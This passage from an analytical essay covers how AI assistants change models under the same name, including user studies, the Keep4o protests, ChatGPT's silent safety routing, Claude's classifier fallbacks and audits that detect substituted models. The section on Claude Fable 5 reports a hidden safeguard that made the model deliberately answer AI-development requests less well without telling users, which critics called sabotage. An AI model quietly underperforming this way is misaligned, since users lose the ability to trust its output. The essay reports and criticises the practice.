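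To find out how much changed for such a person, a researcher would have to give both models her saved history and her next question. OpenAI could do this with users' consent. Outsiders can no longer do it for the GPT-4o of 2025, which has no dated version.

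## What users expect, notice and want

Even a large change in an assistant doesn't mislead users who expected it. Users who didn't expect it may soon notice, or may not mind. Researchers know a fair amount about people who minded such changes, less about which changes people notice, and almost nothing about which they expect.

### What people take the name to mean

Researchers do not seem to have published any study of what ordinary users think has stayed the same when an assistant keeps its name. Surveys are mostly about products. When Pew Research Center first asked Americans about ChatGPT, in March 2023, 58% had heard of it. Even people who study AI assistants seem to use product names to refer to models. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed technology communities in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks* and received 388 responses. They asked which "AI chat models" people had used in the past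 six months, but the options were names such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so someone who ticked "ChatGPT" could have used GPT-4o, GPT-5 or both.

Evidence about whether users know which model they have is limited to impressions. In his August 2025 blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions people who had only used GPT-4o and didn't know that ChatGPT had a menu of models. Even without knowing the model's name, they may have assumed that OpenAI updates ChatGPT from time to time, as companies do with any app.

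People attached to an AI companion have thought harder about what makes it the same companion. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes Chinese users who moved their companions to another platform during a change in national AI regulation. They judged the result by shared memories, the companion's way of expressing itself and its attitude toward them. Some concluded that it was "still him" and others that they were talking to "a stranger". A different model could follow the old instructions and still behave unfamiliarly.

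Some ChatGPT users tied their companion to one model. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) quotes a user who had an assistant called Rui and wrote after GPT-5 arrived, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that user, the unchanged ChatGPT name didn't mean Rui was still there. People this attentive are the least likely to be misled by the name, so we can learn little from them about someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week.

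Chat logs offer indirect evidence about less attached users. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed about 140,000 sessions recorded with users' consent between April 2023 and May 2024. The sessions came from 7,955 users, identified by anonymized internet address. The researchers separated each opening request into the task and the reusable wording around it, such as "please" or "can you". Tasks kept varying, but most people settled on two to four kinds of wording within about five sessions.

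The site at first offered GPT-3.5, and in October 2023 it added GPT-4 through a separate entrance with the same design. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 users who had held more than three sessions with each model, to see whether they kept their old wording or started exploring again. The researchers measured the distance between texts, which is zero when two texts are identical. The distances among a user's last few GPT-3.5 sessions clustered near zero. The distances between those sessions and the first few with GPT-4 centered on 0.1 to 0.2, about as much variation as beginners show. Chance would very rarely produce such a difference (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶), and the researchers concluded that the new model had led users to explore again.

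The comparison shows only that people departed from their old wording. A user who adopted one new phrase for GPT-4 and stuck to it would also have scored high. The same study found that people word requests differently for different tasks, so some users' wording may have changed because they saved GPT-4 for harder work. Still, the result suggests that people who know they have a new model don't carry on exactly as before. These 246 users had chosen the new model themselves and could see which one they were using. If OpenAI had switched them to GPT-4 without telling them, they might have kept their habits, but nobody has tested that.

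The wording of users' questions is also a poor measure of their trust. The woman with the medicines could carefully rewrite her question for a new model and still believe its answer about drug combinations.

### Why reports of a change need blind tests

People's experience of an AI system depends partly on what they believe about it. Researchers call this a *placebo effect*, after the inactive pills that can make patients feel better. Thomas Kosch and colleagues had shown that people rated their performance higher when they believed an adaptive AI was helping them. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) then tested whether a discouraging description of the AI would reverse the effect.

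Researchers told 66 people that an AI would adjust the pace of a letter-recognition task to their stress, measured by electrodes on their fingers, but there was no AI. One group read that the system improved performance, and the other that it made performance worse and raised stress. Even so, both groups expected to do better with the system switched on, and the 64 people in the final analysis did somewhat better when they believed it was on. In an online replication with 95 people, the negative description again did not lower expectations.

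Later work used labels much closer to those in a model picker. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people in Britain a choice of two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both ran on GPT-4o mini. Some participants also saw an energy label, which gave the three-star model a B and the five-star model an F. Of those who saw the energy label, 39.3% chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7% of those who didn't.

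Among the 173 people who saw the energy label, those who chose the three-star model were less satisfied than those who chose the other (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33), although both groups had used the same model. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of person who picks the greener option, since people chose for themselves. Klesel and Messer reduced this problem by comparing only people who had seen the same labels, but they would have needed to assign people to a label at random to remove it.

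If a star rating can have this effect, so can the news that OpenAI has replaced a favorite model. Most people who called GPT-5 cold in August 2025 knew they were talking to GPT-5, and some would probably have found GPT-4o colder if it had been labeled GPT-5. The claim that nobody notices a model change is just as uncertain. A user who hasn't heard of a change may blame an odd answer on how she worded her question, but she might have taken the same answer as proof of a new model if she had read the news that morning.

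### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI laboratories, compared the two models at the center of the protests, chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest. The older model was the retuned version people had been using in ChatGPT. The 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on subjects such as sensitive life advice, venting and small talk. They wrote their own messages and saw replies from both models without knowing which was which.

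Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% a tie. This gap does not establish a clear preference for GPT-4o, although Surge AI describes it as one. If people had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, even if every conversation had a different evaluator. The evaluators marked GPT-4o as having some problem with flattery in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They found GPT-4o more natural and GPT-5 better at asking what the person wanted to do next. More than half of each model's replies sounded robotic to them.

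On a public blind-voting site, by contrast, a slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*. This count is weak evidence because people choose whether to post their results, and surprising ones are more fun to share.

GPT-5 had a larger lead in fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared short stories that the two models had written from the same 20 premises. GPT-5 got 60.0% of their overall votes at its automatic setting and 62.9% when told to think hard. Its share for empathy was 68.6%, although many people had called the model cold. But across all the story pairs in the study, including some by other models, any two readers agreed only 53.8% of the time, where chance would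 give 50%, so the average preference is a poor guide to what any one reader prefers.

The researchers also had language models judge the stories, and these chose GPT-5 in all 40 of its pairs with GPT-4o, far more often than the readers did. This is a reason for caution about Keeman and Keeman's finding that empathy had not changed, which also relied on a language model's scores.

Complaints that a newer model is worse at conversation could have begun with GPT-4o. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), human raters tended to prefer GPT-3.5's replies to those of GPT-4o, the model that people later campaigned to save as uniquely warm. When the researchers re-examined 60 replies on which the scores differed, GPT-4o seemed wordier and less engaging.

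### Preferring a model and recognizing it

All these tests measure preference. People can divide evenly between two models that are very easy to tell apart, so Surge AI's near tie doesn't mean that evaluators couldn't have said which model was which. The creator of the voting site told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which".

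That remark is about answers compared side by side, but a user of ChatGPT sees one answer at a time and has to compare it with her memory of others, usually on different subjects. If the model changes during a conversation, the change may also be harder to notice. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model that takes over a conversation writes more like the previous model, because it continues from that model's text. The similarity was strongest at the start of a reply, and mostly weak once the user turned to an unrelated task.

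Some users notice changes that nobody has pointed out to them. The best example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI had barely announced it, but users were mocking it within days. That was an extreme case, and a few people noticed and told the rest, so it doesn't show how many others would have noticed on their own. The forum posts about GPT-5 answering in place of GPT-4o are weaker evidence, because the app listed GPT-5 under the answers.

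We also can't tell from complaints how often people report a change that never happened. An assistant's answers vary even when the model stays the same, so anyone who uses one daily will sooner or later get a curt reply and wonder whether the model has changed. To find out whether users can detect a new model, researchers have to subtract these false alarms, which requires a comparison group whose model has not changed.

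### What the Keep4o posts show

There is far more evidence that some people care. Lai collected 1,482 English #keep4o posts from 381 accounts on X, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and agreed on ten categories for what they expressed. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence, such as relying on GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business. About 27% described attachment, often in the language of friendship or mourning, and 6.3% described both. Most posts fitted none of the ten categories.

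Lai also compared posts that mentioned losing the choice of model with posts that didn't. People wrote about rights, consent or fair treatment in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned the loss and 14.9% of the others. They were not detectably more likely to write about grief or betrayal. In 31 posts, people called the change "forced" or something similar, and 51.6% of these mentioned rights, though the sample is too small for a firm figure. People can evidently resent having no say about a model without feeling that they have lost a friend.

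Wu studied the movement for much longer. From posts on X between August 2025 and March 2026, Wu gathered 61,846 in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, leaving out replies and reposts. GPT-4o mini then sorted them according to written definitions. It judged 57,419 clear enough to classify and found a reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for objecting to its treatment, in 22,879 of them. A post could count toward two reasons:

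| Reason | Posts | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 8,403 | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and quality of answers | 7,002 | 30.6% |
| User rights and legitimacy | 6,691 | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.2% |
| Personalized support and shared history | 2,597 | 11.4% |

Attachment is the largest category here too, but by a much smaller margin than in Lai's sample. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because they used different categories and Lai's posts came from the nine days around the first removal. By March 2026, the movement had had months to develop its arguments about rights.

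Wu separately counted what people asked for. Among 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46.3% wanted OpenAI to be more accountable and 42.1% wanted access to GPT-4o. Accountability included disclosing and explaining major changes, but also answering users' concerns and taking responsibility for decisions, so the result only partly supports the view that a company may keep the name if it says what it has changed. About a fifth of the posts with a demand objected to OpenAI's interventions in the model's behavior, such as routing, and only 1.1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

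No category in either study covers complaints that the name ChatGPT had misled anyone. This is unsurprising, because people who post under the name of a particular model know that it is being taken away. Their posts are good evidence of what they valued in GPT-4o, but not of what an unchanged product name leads other people to believe.

They are not typical users either. Both studies count posts, and accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten each, so a few very active people can shift the percentages. Lai points out that people on social media also write for an audience and may heighten their grief or anger. Wu used a model to sort the posts, which adds more uncertainty. In a check on 200 posts, one human researcher's labels agreed moderately well with the majority label from five models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the six main reasons scored between 0.52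 and 0.80, and trust and relational continuity scored 0.62. Wu has not yet checked how the model sorted demands in this way, so the 46.3% is less certain than the figures in the table.

### What other users seem to want

Comments from outside the hashtag are similarly mixed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of a friend, and an English-speaking user who complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly and sometimes contradicted itself. Both wanted to be able to choose the earlier model. Studies of companion apps find stronger reactions. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* cites an analysis of 30 disruptions to such apps, which found that expressions of anxiety, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately afterwards in users' Reddit communities. Most people don't use ChatGPT as a companion, so these reactions are at the strong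 end of the range.

Other users have no strong feelings about the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, only one user in a thousand was still choosing it on a given day, and free users apparently cared more about short waits than about getting a reasoning model. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, the two most common frustrations were invented facts and restrictions on content. Changing models was not one of them, even though the respondents follow AI closely and the survey took place a few months after GPT-5's troubled launch. The question may have steered them away from that complaint, since it asked about the limitations of AI chat models and not about how companies run them.

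The same survey found that 82.4% of 170 active users had more than one assistant. Someone who can ask both Claude and ChatGPT depends less on either staying the same, and can compare a strange answer from one with the other's answer. People who answer surveys about AI are therefore probably less vulnerable to an unnoticed change than people who have only one assistant and little interest in how it works.

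Whether people care which model they get also depends on what they know about the differences between models. The woman with the medicines might sincerely say that she doesn't mind, because she assumes all the models are equally good on drug combinations. Her answer would change if someone showed her the new model's mistakes. Researchers who survey people about whether they want to hear about new models should therefore first show them, or at least half of them, an example of an answer that changed with a new model.

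### The experiment that is missing

The closest existing design comes from research on Replika, a companion app. For one experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), researchers recruited 418 people, kept the 302 who actually used AI companions, and asked them to imagine an update. Some read that the companion thought and acted as before, some that its command of language had improved, and some that it was now in love with more than 600 other users. This design can show how people feel about a change described to them, but researchers would have to leave out the description to learn what people infer from a name.

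They could give regular users of AI an assistant with an invented name for a month, all on the same model, and then divide them at random into six groups. Half would keep the model and half would get a new one. Within each half, a third would see the old name and no notice, a third would see the old name with a notice that a new model now answers, and a third would see a new name. Each group would answer a different question:

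| | Old name, no notice | Old name, with notice | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model kept** | How many people report a change that never happened? | What does a notice do by itself? | What does a name do by itself? |
| **Model replaced** | How many people notice an unannounced change? | Does the notice make them check where they need to? | Does a new name do so better than a notice? |

The two models would have to differ in known ways, but their answers would have to look alike. The first might be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, and the second the reverse. As in the experiment with Marvin, participants would earn money for accepting right answers and lose more for accepting wrong ones. They could check any answer, but checking would take some time. The main result would be the number of wrong answers people accepted on the subject where they had learned to trust the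 first model. A second pair of models could differ in candor instead, with one more likely to approve a bad plan.

Questions about the assistant should come last, because they would put people on their guard. Researchers could begin by asking whether anything had changed during the month, and when. They could then ask how likely the assistant was to repeat advice it had given in the first week, and why. After explaining the experiment, they could ask whether people felt misled and whether they would have wanted to know. The explanation is also ethically required, because one group would have received a false notice. For the same reason, the questions should concern invented cases and not anyone's real medicines.

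The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 10% of people reported a change when the model was the same and 15% did when it was new. Researchers would need about 700 people in each of six groups, or 4,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

If people given a new model without notice accepted more wrong answers than people who were told about the change, keeping quiet would have harmed them. If people checked more when the old model was only renamed, they must have trusted it partly because of its old name. If neither a notice nor a new name affected what people checked, users might still be mistaken about the assistant, but critics would need a better remedy than telling them.

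A month is short compared with the year the woman with the medicines spent learning what to check. OpenAI could study longer relationships, partly without deceiving anyone, because it releases new models gradually. For a few days, some people on the same plan have the new model under the name ChatGPT while others still have the old one. The company could ask both groups whether ChatGPT had changed lately. Some people in each group would have read about the release, but if OpenAI chose at random who got the new model first, the news would affect both groups' answers about equally.

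## Switching models within a conversation

Anyone can look up the date when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model. But a router or a fallback can also change the model between two messages and change it back for the next one. No changelog lists these switches, because they depend on what each user has typed. Users learn of a switch only if the app displays it or they can tell from the answer.

### How a router chooses a model

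When GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT in August 2025, its name covered a fast model that OpenAI called gpt-5-main, a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, and a smaller "mini" version of each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the app handled a message roughly like this:

1. The router assessed the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question and whether the answer would need tools. It also took account of direct requests for more thought, such as "think hard about this".
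2. It sent the message to gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking.
3. If the user had reached a usage limit, a mini version answered instead.

OpenAI kept training the router after release, using data on when users switched models themselves, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. The router could therefore start sending the same kind of question to a different model, even if OpenAI had changed neither model.

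A router chooses a model before any has answered, and tries to pick one that suits the question. A fallback overrides a choice that the user or the router has already made. The difference affects what users can reasonably expect, because those who leave ChatGPT on its automatic setting, rather than picking a model by name, have let software choose for them.

Even on the automatic setting, the name "GPT-5" covered more than one model. OpenAI lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. GPT-4o and o3 had been separate entries in the old menu. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 makes it unclear what "the model" is, because routing and safety mechanisms now count as part of it. GPT-4 may have had a router too, but Fortune (2025) noted that people outside OpenAI don't know whether it did.

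### The dispute of September 2025

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI said the router would also begin sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It gave the example of a conversation with signs of acute distress. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

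The company mentioned the plan in the post's subtitle, but most of the post was about parental controls and expert advisers, and many subscribers evidently hadn't read it. They found out later that month, when some of their messages got answers that didn't sound like the model they had picked. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that people objected to losing their chosen model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive, and one user called the model picker "basically UI theater". Subscribers could not turn the switching off, and it was not clear when it happened.

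On 28 September Turley explained that ChatGPT switched models message by message, and only temporarily. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented the measure as a safeguard for acute distress, whereas Turley now spoke of sensitive and emotional topics in general. The announcement had given distress only as an example, so OpenAI had not contradicted itself. Still, a subscriber who had read the announcement could reasonably have thought that the measure didn't apply to her complaints about her sister.

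Accounts differ on how visible the switches were. The Decoder wrote that a switch became obvious only if the user asked ChatGPT about it. But in *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, a subscriber complained about GPT-5 answers that the app had labeled. The app may have labeled only some kinds of switch, or most people may never have looked.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch models. In Keeman and Keeman's test, GPT-4o twice failed to recognize that a teenager was in crisis, and a company with a model that does this better should use it. But that doesn't justify leaving the answer unlabeled. A label might feel like a rebuff to a person in distress, or teach her which words to avoid to keep the model she liked, though the model's name in small type under the answer is unlikely to feel like much of a rebuff. Neither OpenAI's post nor Turley's statement gives either risk as a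 reason to omit a label.

### Claude's visible fallbacks

Anthropic's apps also replace the user's chosen model for some requests, but they announce it. Small automated AI systems called *classifiers* check each request to the stronger Claude models for signs of dangerous use, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and the development of advanced AI. If a classifier flags the request, a less capable Claude model usually answers it in the same conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes what the user then sees, and the comparison with ChatGPT a year earlier is mostly in Anthropic's favor:

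| | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Claude, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What causes a switch | A sensitive or emotional topic | A request that a safety classifier flags |
| How the user can tell | By asking, or from a label if there is one | From a notice and a label on the answer |
| Which model gets the next message | The chosen one, unless that message is sensitive too | The second one, until the user switches back |
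| Whether the user can turn it off | No | Yes, but flagged requests then pause the conversation |

The model picker stays on the second model, so it correctly shows which model will answer next. But someone who dismisses the notice without reading it will get the weaker model for all her later questions, including harmless ones. She can switch back, though the same check may move her again if the flagged request is still in the conversation.

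The notice also can't always identify a mistake by the user, because she may not have made one. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. Turning off automatic switching doesn't get her an answer from the stronger model, but it lets her decide whether to rephrase the request or send it to the weaker one.

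People can easily miss a change in the model behind their answers, even when the fallback is visible. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because it wanted to release the model before it had learned to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a more precise classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The company expected people to notice this most on everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means.

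Suppose the woman with the medicines had kept Fable 5 selected in the menu since June. An Opus model might have answered most of her questions about drug combinations until August, and she would have learned which of its answers to trust. Fable 5 would then have started answering those questions, even though neither model had changed. The only sign on her screen would have been that a notice stopped appearing.

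### The limit that Claude Fable 5 did not show

Anthropic had intended one of Fable 5's safeguards to be invisible to users. It applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively than it could, rather than hand them to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

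Anthropic worried that its models could speed up work at other AI developers that might not take equivalent precautions. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it thought a rule alone would not stop those most willing to break it. A spokesperson later also cited national security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

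Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and the protests began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics thought a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling that Anthropic would degrade his access to an advanced model in an underhand way.

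Some critics objected to the limit itself rather than its secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for advanced AI research while hindering everyone else, an objection that would still apply if Anthropic notified every affected user. By contrast, the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic was entitled to refuse this help and that its serious mistake was doing so without telling people.

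On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as in cybersecurity and biology, and software developers would receive a reason for the refusal. The 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company had replaced the safeguard and rewritten the passages about it.

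*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation for the original decision. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice no longer appears, and building a safeguard that withstands this takes time. With a hidden safeguard, Anthropic could release the model sooner, target the safeguard more narrowly and interfere with very few innocent requests.

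Anthropic warned that making the limit visible might lead to more false positives, harmless requests that the classifiers flag by mistake. Some researchers whom the hidden version would not have affected presumably got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. But they knew about the switch, and could rephrase the question or use another company's model.

Under the hidden version, nobody working in the field could have known which answers to distrust. A researcher who got a poor suggestion from Fable 5 would have struggled to rule out that the model was holding back, however rare that was, rather than making an ordinary mistake. This uncertainty would have affected many more people than the 0.03% figure suggests.

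A label naming the model would not have helped researchers, because Fable 5 was the model answering. The system card disclosed the limit on one of its 319 pages, but researchers also needed to know when it was affecting their own work.

### What a switch does to the conversation

When a second model takes over a conversation, it often answers differently than it would in a new one, because its input contains the earlier exchange, including answers that another model wrote.

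*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with nine models from several companies. One model gave all the answers in a conversation except the last, and another gave the last. The researchers compared that final answer with the one the second model gave after writing all the earlier answers itself. They did this for all 72 ordered pairs of different models, on 200 conversations from each of two tests.

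In the first test, the models answered ten questions in a row about a passage of text. In the second, they had to follow instructions, such as how long an answer should be or which words it had to include, that accumulated over three turns, and an answer counted as a success only if it obeyed all of them. The switch made a statistically significant difference for 16 of the 72 pairs on the reading test and 18 on the instruction test, compared with about four on each that would be expected by chance.

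Some of the differences were large. On the instruction test, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded about 8 percentage points less often when it took over from GPT-5-nano, a very small model, than when it had written the earlier answers itself. GPT-5-nano did 13 points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers than after its own, apparently because Sonnet's answers gave it good examples to follow.

Even when a model improves in this way, the switch can leave the user worse off. On the reading test, where 100 is a perfect score, GPT-5-nano scored 68.9 on the last question by itself and 73.1 when it took over from Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's earlier answers had helped GPT-5-nano, but Gemini scored 78.6 when it finished its own conversation, so the user would have been better off without the switch.

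Switching between models from the same company may be less disruptive, although the evidence is mixed. On the reading test, switches among three GPT-5 models changed almost nothing. On the instruction test, GPT-5-nano scored about 11 points higher when it took over from GPT-5.2 than when it handled the whole conversation. Switches between the two Claude models had no detectable effect on either test.

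The reading test suggests how a model's mistakes can persist after another model takes over. The second model had the passage throughout and could have checked the earlier answers against it. Khraishi and colleagues think that it sometimes treated those answers as settled and tried to stay consistent with them. If the same happens in conversations about personal problems, a more careful model that takes over halfway may be slow to correct the earlier model's bad advice. This is a guess, because both tests had answers that a computer could score, and neither involved advice or distress.

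The second model's tendency to write like the first also makes a switch harder to detect. *Contagious Fingerprints* reports tests of a classifier that was trained to recognize which model had written a text and set to wrongly reject about one in twenty genuine replies from Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had written the whole conversation, the classifier recognized 87% of its replies as not being Sonnet's. When Haiku took over after four of Sonnet's answers, the rate was only 54%. For a DeepSeek model replacing Sonnet, it fell from 97% to 72%. The drop was much smaller when OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the first model, and the classifier still caught 94% of the replies after GPT-6 Luna took over.

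To find out what the second model was copying, the researcher had a third model rewrite the earlier answers in its own style, keeping the content. The second model's next reply became more like the third model's writing. So it was imitating the style of the earlier answers, and some of the resemblance remained six turns later.

These figures describe a classifier, and people may do better or worse. But they suggest that a user who relies on tone to notice a switch will often be wrongly reassured, because the new model can sound like the old one and still be wrong about different things.

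### Asking the assistant which model it is

In September 2025, Turley advised users to ask ChatGPT which model was active. Even a truthful answer could mislead them, because the app switched models message by message. The question "Which model are you?" was a new message, and not a sensitive one, so the model the user had picked would normally answer it. That model would correctly give its own name, although a different model had written the reply that made the user suspicious. OpenAI could avoid this by telling the model which model had written each earlier reply, but Turley promised only that ChatGPT would name the active model.

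A model also cannot reliably identify itself. It can repeat what the company wrote in the system prompt or what it learned in training, which may include much text about other assistants. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, the DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. When the researcher added a system prompt like one a dishonest reseller might use, every substitute model claimed to be the one the customer had paid for.

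If OpenAI puts the right model name in the system prompt, ChatGPT will usually give that name when asked. The user is then relying on OpenAI's word, just as if she had read a label, and the model's answer adds no independent evidence.

A complaint from summer 2026 shows how hard such answers are to interpret. In *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Phoebe2 reported that the assistant now identified itself as GPT-5.5 Thinking in conversations begun with GPT-5.6. According to Phoebe2, it also gave an earlier end date for its training data, sometimes August 2025 and sometimes December, and had lost its bold, direct personality. These changes fit a real switch, but a single model has only one end date, so either more than one model was answering or at least one of the dates was wrong.

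### Labels and exported data

Users have better evidence when the app records which model answered. In May 2026 a subscriber who had picked GPT-5.5 Thinking found that the app labeled every reply as GPT-5.4 Thinking. The subscriber then downloaded the account's data from OpenAI, according to *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*. For every message, the data listed both the model selected and the model that had answered, which was always GPT-5.4.

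The subscriber, a translator, had noticed the tone change from one day to the next. Eleven days after the change, the translator wrote in the same thread that they still didn't know whether it was a bug or a test. OpenAI's support staff had said only that an internal team was reviewing the case. Every answer had a label, so the switch was less silent than the thread's title suggests, but the translator had no explanation and no way back to GPT-5.5.

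Other complaints, made after GPT-5.6 was released that July, are more troubling because the label itself may have been wrong. *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models* reported that the app displayed GPT-5.6 while the data it received from OpenAI's servers named a mini version of GPT-5.5. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user described the same mismatch and said that the mini model's answers were labeled "5.6 Sol used".

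These reports come from a few people, and OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed them. They also do not establish which record was right. The entry that named the mini model could have been out of date while GPT-5.6 generated the responses. The label, the exported data and the assistant's own answer all come from OpenAI, so when they disagree, the user can tell that one is wrong but not which.

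### Auditing a model by its answers

Researchers have developed tests that need only a model's answers. They designed these mainly to check *gateways*, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one.

Let P be the range of answers the genuine model gives to some question, together with how often it gives each one. Let R be the same for the substitute, and let ε (epsilon) be the share of requests that go to the substitute. The customer then receives answers from the mixture

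(1 − ε)P + εR

ε is 0 if the service is honest and 1 if it replaces the model every time. The auditor collects answers and tests whether they are consistent with ε = 0.

Small shares are hard to detect because most of the answers are genuine. Suppose ε is 0.05, so the substitute handles one request in twenty. The chance that 20 answers are all genuine is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one comes from the substitute is about 0.64. An auditor would need 59 answers to raise that chance to 0.95.

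She would also have to recognize the substitute's answers. If her test detected only half of them, the chance of catching at least one among 20 answers would fall to 0.40. If the test wrongly flagged one genuine answer in 50, it would flag at least one of an honest service's 20 answers about a third of the time. So auditors count flagged answers and raise an alarm only when there are more than an honest service would be likely to produce.

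Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detect substituted models by asking for random numbers or short random strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Gemma, an open model from Google, chose 3 as its "random" digit 94% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 17 models, an auditor needed about 64 requests to distinguish a typical dishonest service from an honest one when a substitute model handled 5% of requests, 32 when it handled 10%, and 8 when it handled 40%.

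A stricter version of the test, designed to limit false positives, used 80 requests and a substitute model that handled 30% of them. On average, it detected 85% of the dishonest services and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the honest ones. These results exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models because their answers were too similar for the test to work well. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, such as those from the same family, which are also the models that ChatGPT and Claude are most likely to switch between.

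Long conversations cause another problem, because earlier messages change a model's response patterns. Late in a conversation, the digit Gemma produced most often was usually 7. An auditor who had learned its patterns from new conversations would have wrongly accused the service of switching models every time. The test proposed in *Contagious Fingerprints* avoids this by sending the same conversation to the official version of the model four times and checking whether the suspect reply stands out from the four new ones. When the auditor checked four replies in each conversation, the test detected 81% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the conversations without one. Auditing one conversation with Claude Sonnet cost about 45 cents.

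### Why app users can't run these audits

Both methods require samples from a source that the auditor trusts to provide the genuine model. A gateway's customer can get them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone who suspects ChatGPT of switching models has no comparable source, because OpenAI would supply both the suspect answers and the reference samples.

She could compare ChatGPT with OpenAI's API, assuming that the API, at least, provides the model it names. But a difference would prove little, because OpenAI sometimes tunes a model for the app, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and the app adds its own system prompt and the user's stored memories. Even small technical differences can affect the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies that offered the same open model, they could tell the companies apart in 14 of 15 pairs because each company compressed and ran the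 model differently.

The simple formula also assumes that the substitute is equally likely to answer any request, but ChatGPT's safety routing depends on the topic. A user could ask for random digits a thousand times without triggering it and conclude that ε was 0, even if another model answered every message she wrote about her divorce. To detect this routing, she would have to send many sensitive messages and compare the answers with trusted replies to the same messages. An audit with random digits would also have missed Fable 5's hidden limit, which applied only to certain requests.

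OpenAI and Anthropic could let an outside auditor check their model labels against internal records. Khraishi and colleagues advise companies to log which model wrote each turn so that they can watch for problems just after a switch. An auditor could take a sample of those logs, with users' consent, and compare the model that answered with the name on the user's screen. The sample could include the sensitive messages that an outside test is least likely to reach.

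## What consumer law asks when the product behind a name changes

Users can seldom check which model answered them, so they depend on what the company tells them. In the European Union, companies have a legal duty to tell consumers when they change a digital service. The United States has no such general duty, and an American user would usually have to show that the company had deceived her.

### The European rule on changing a digital service

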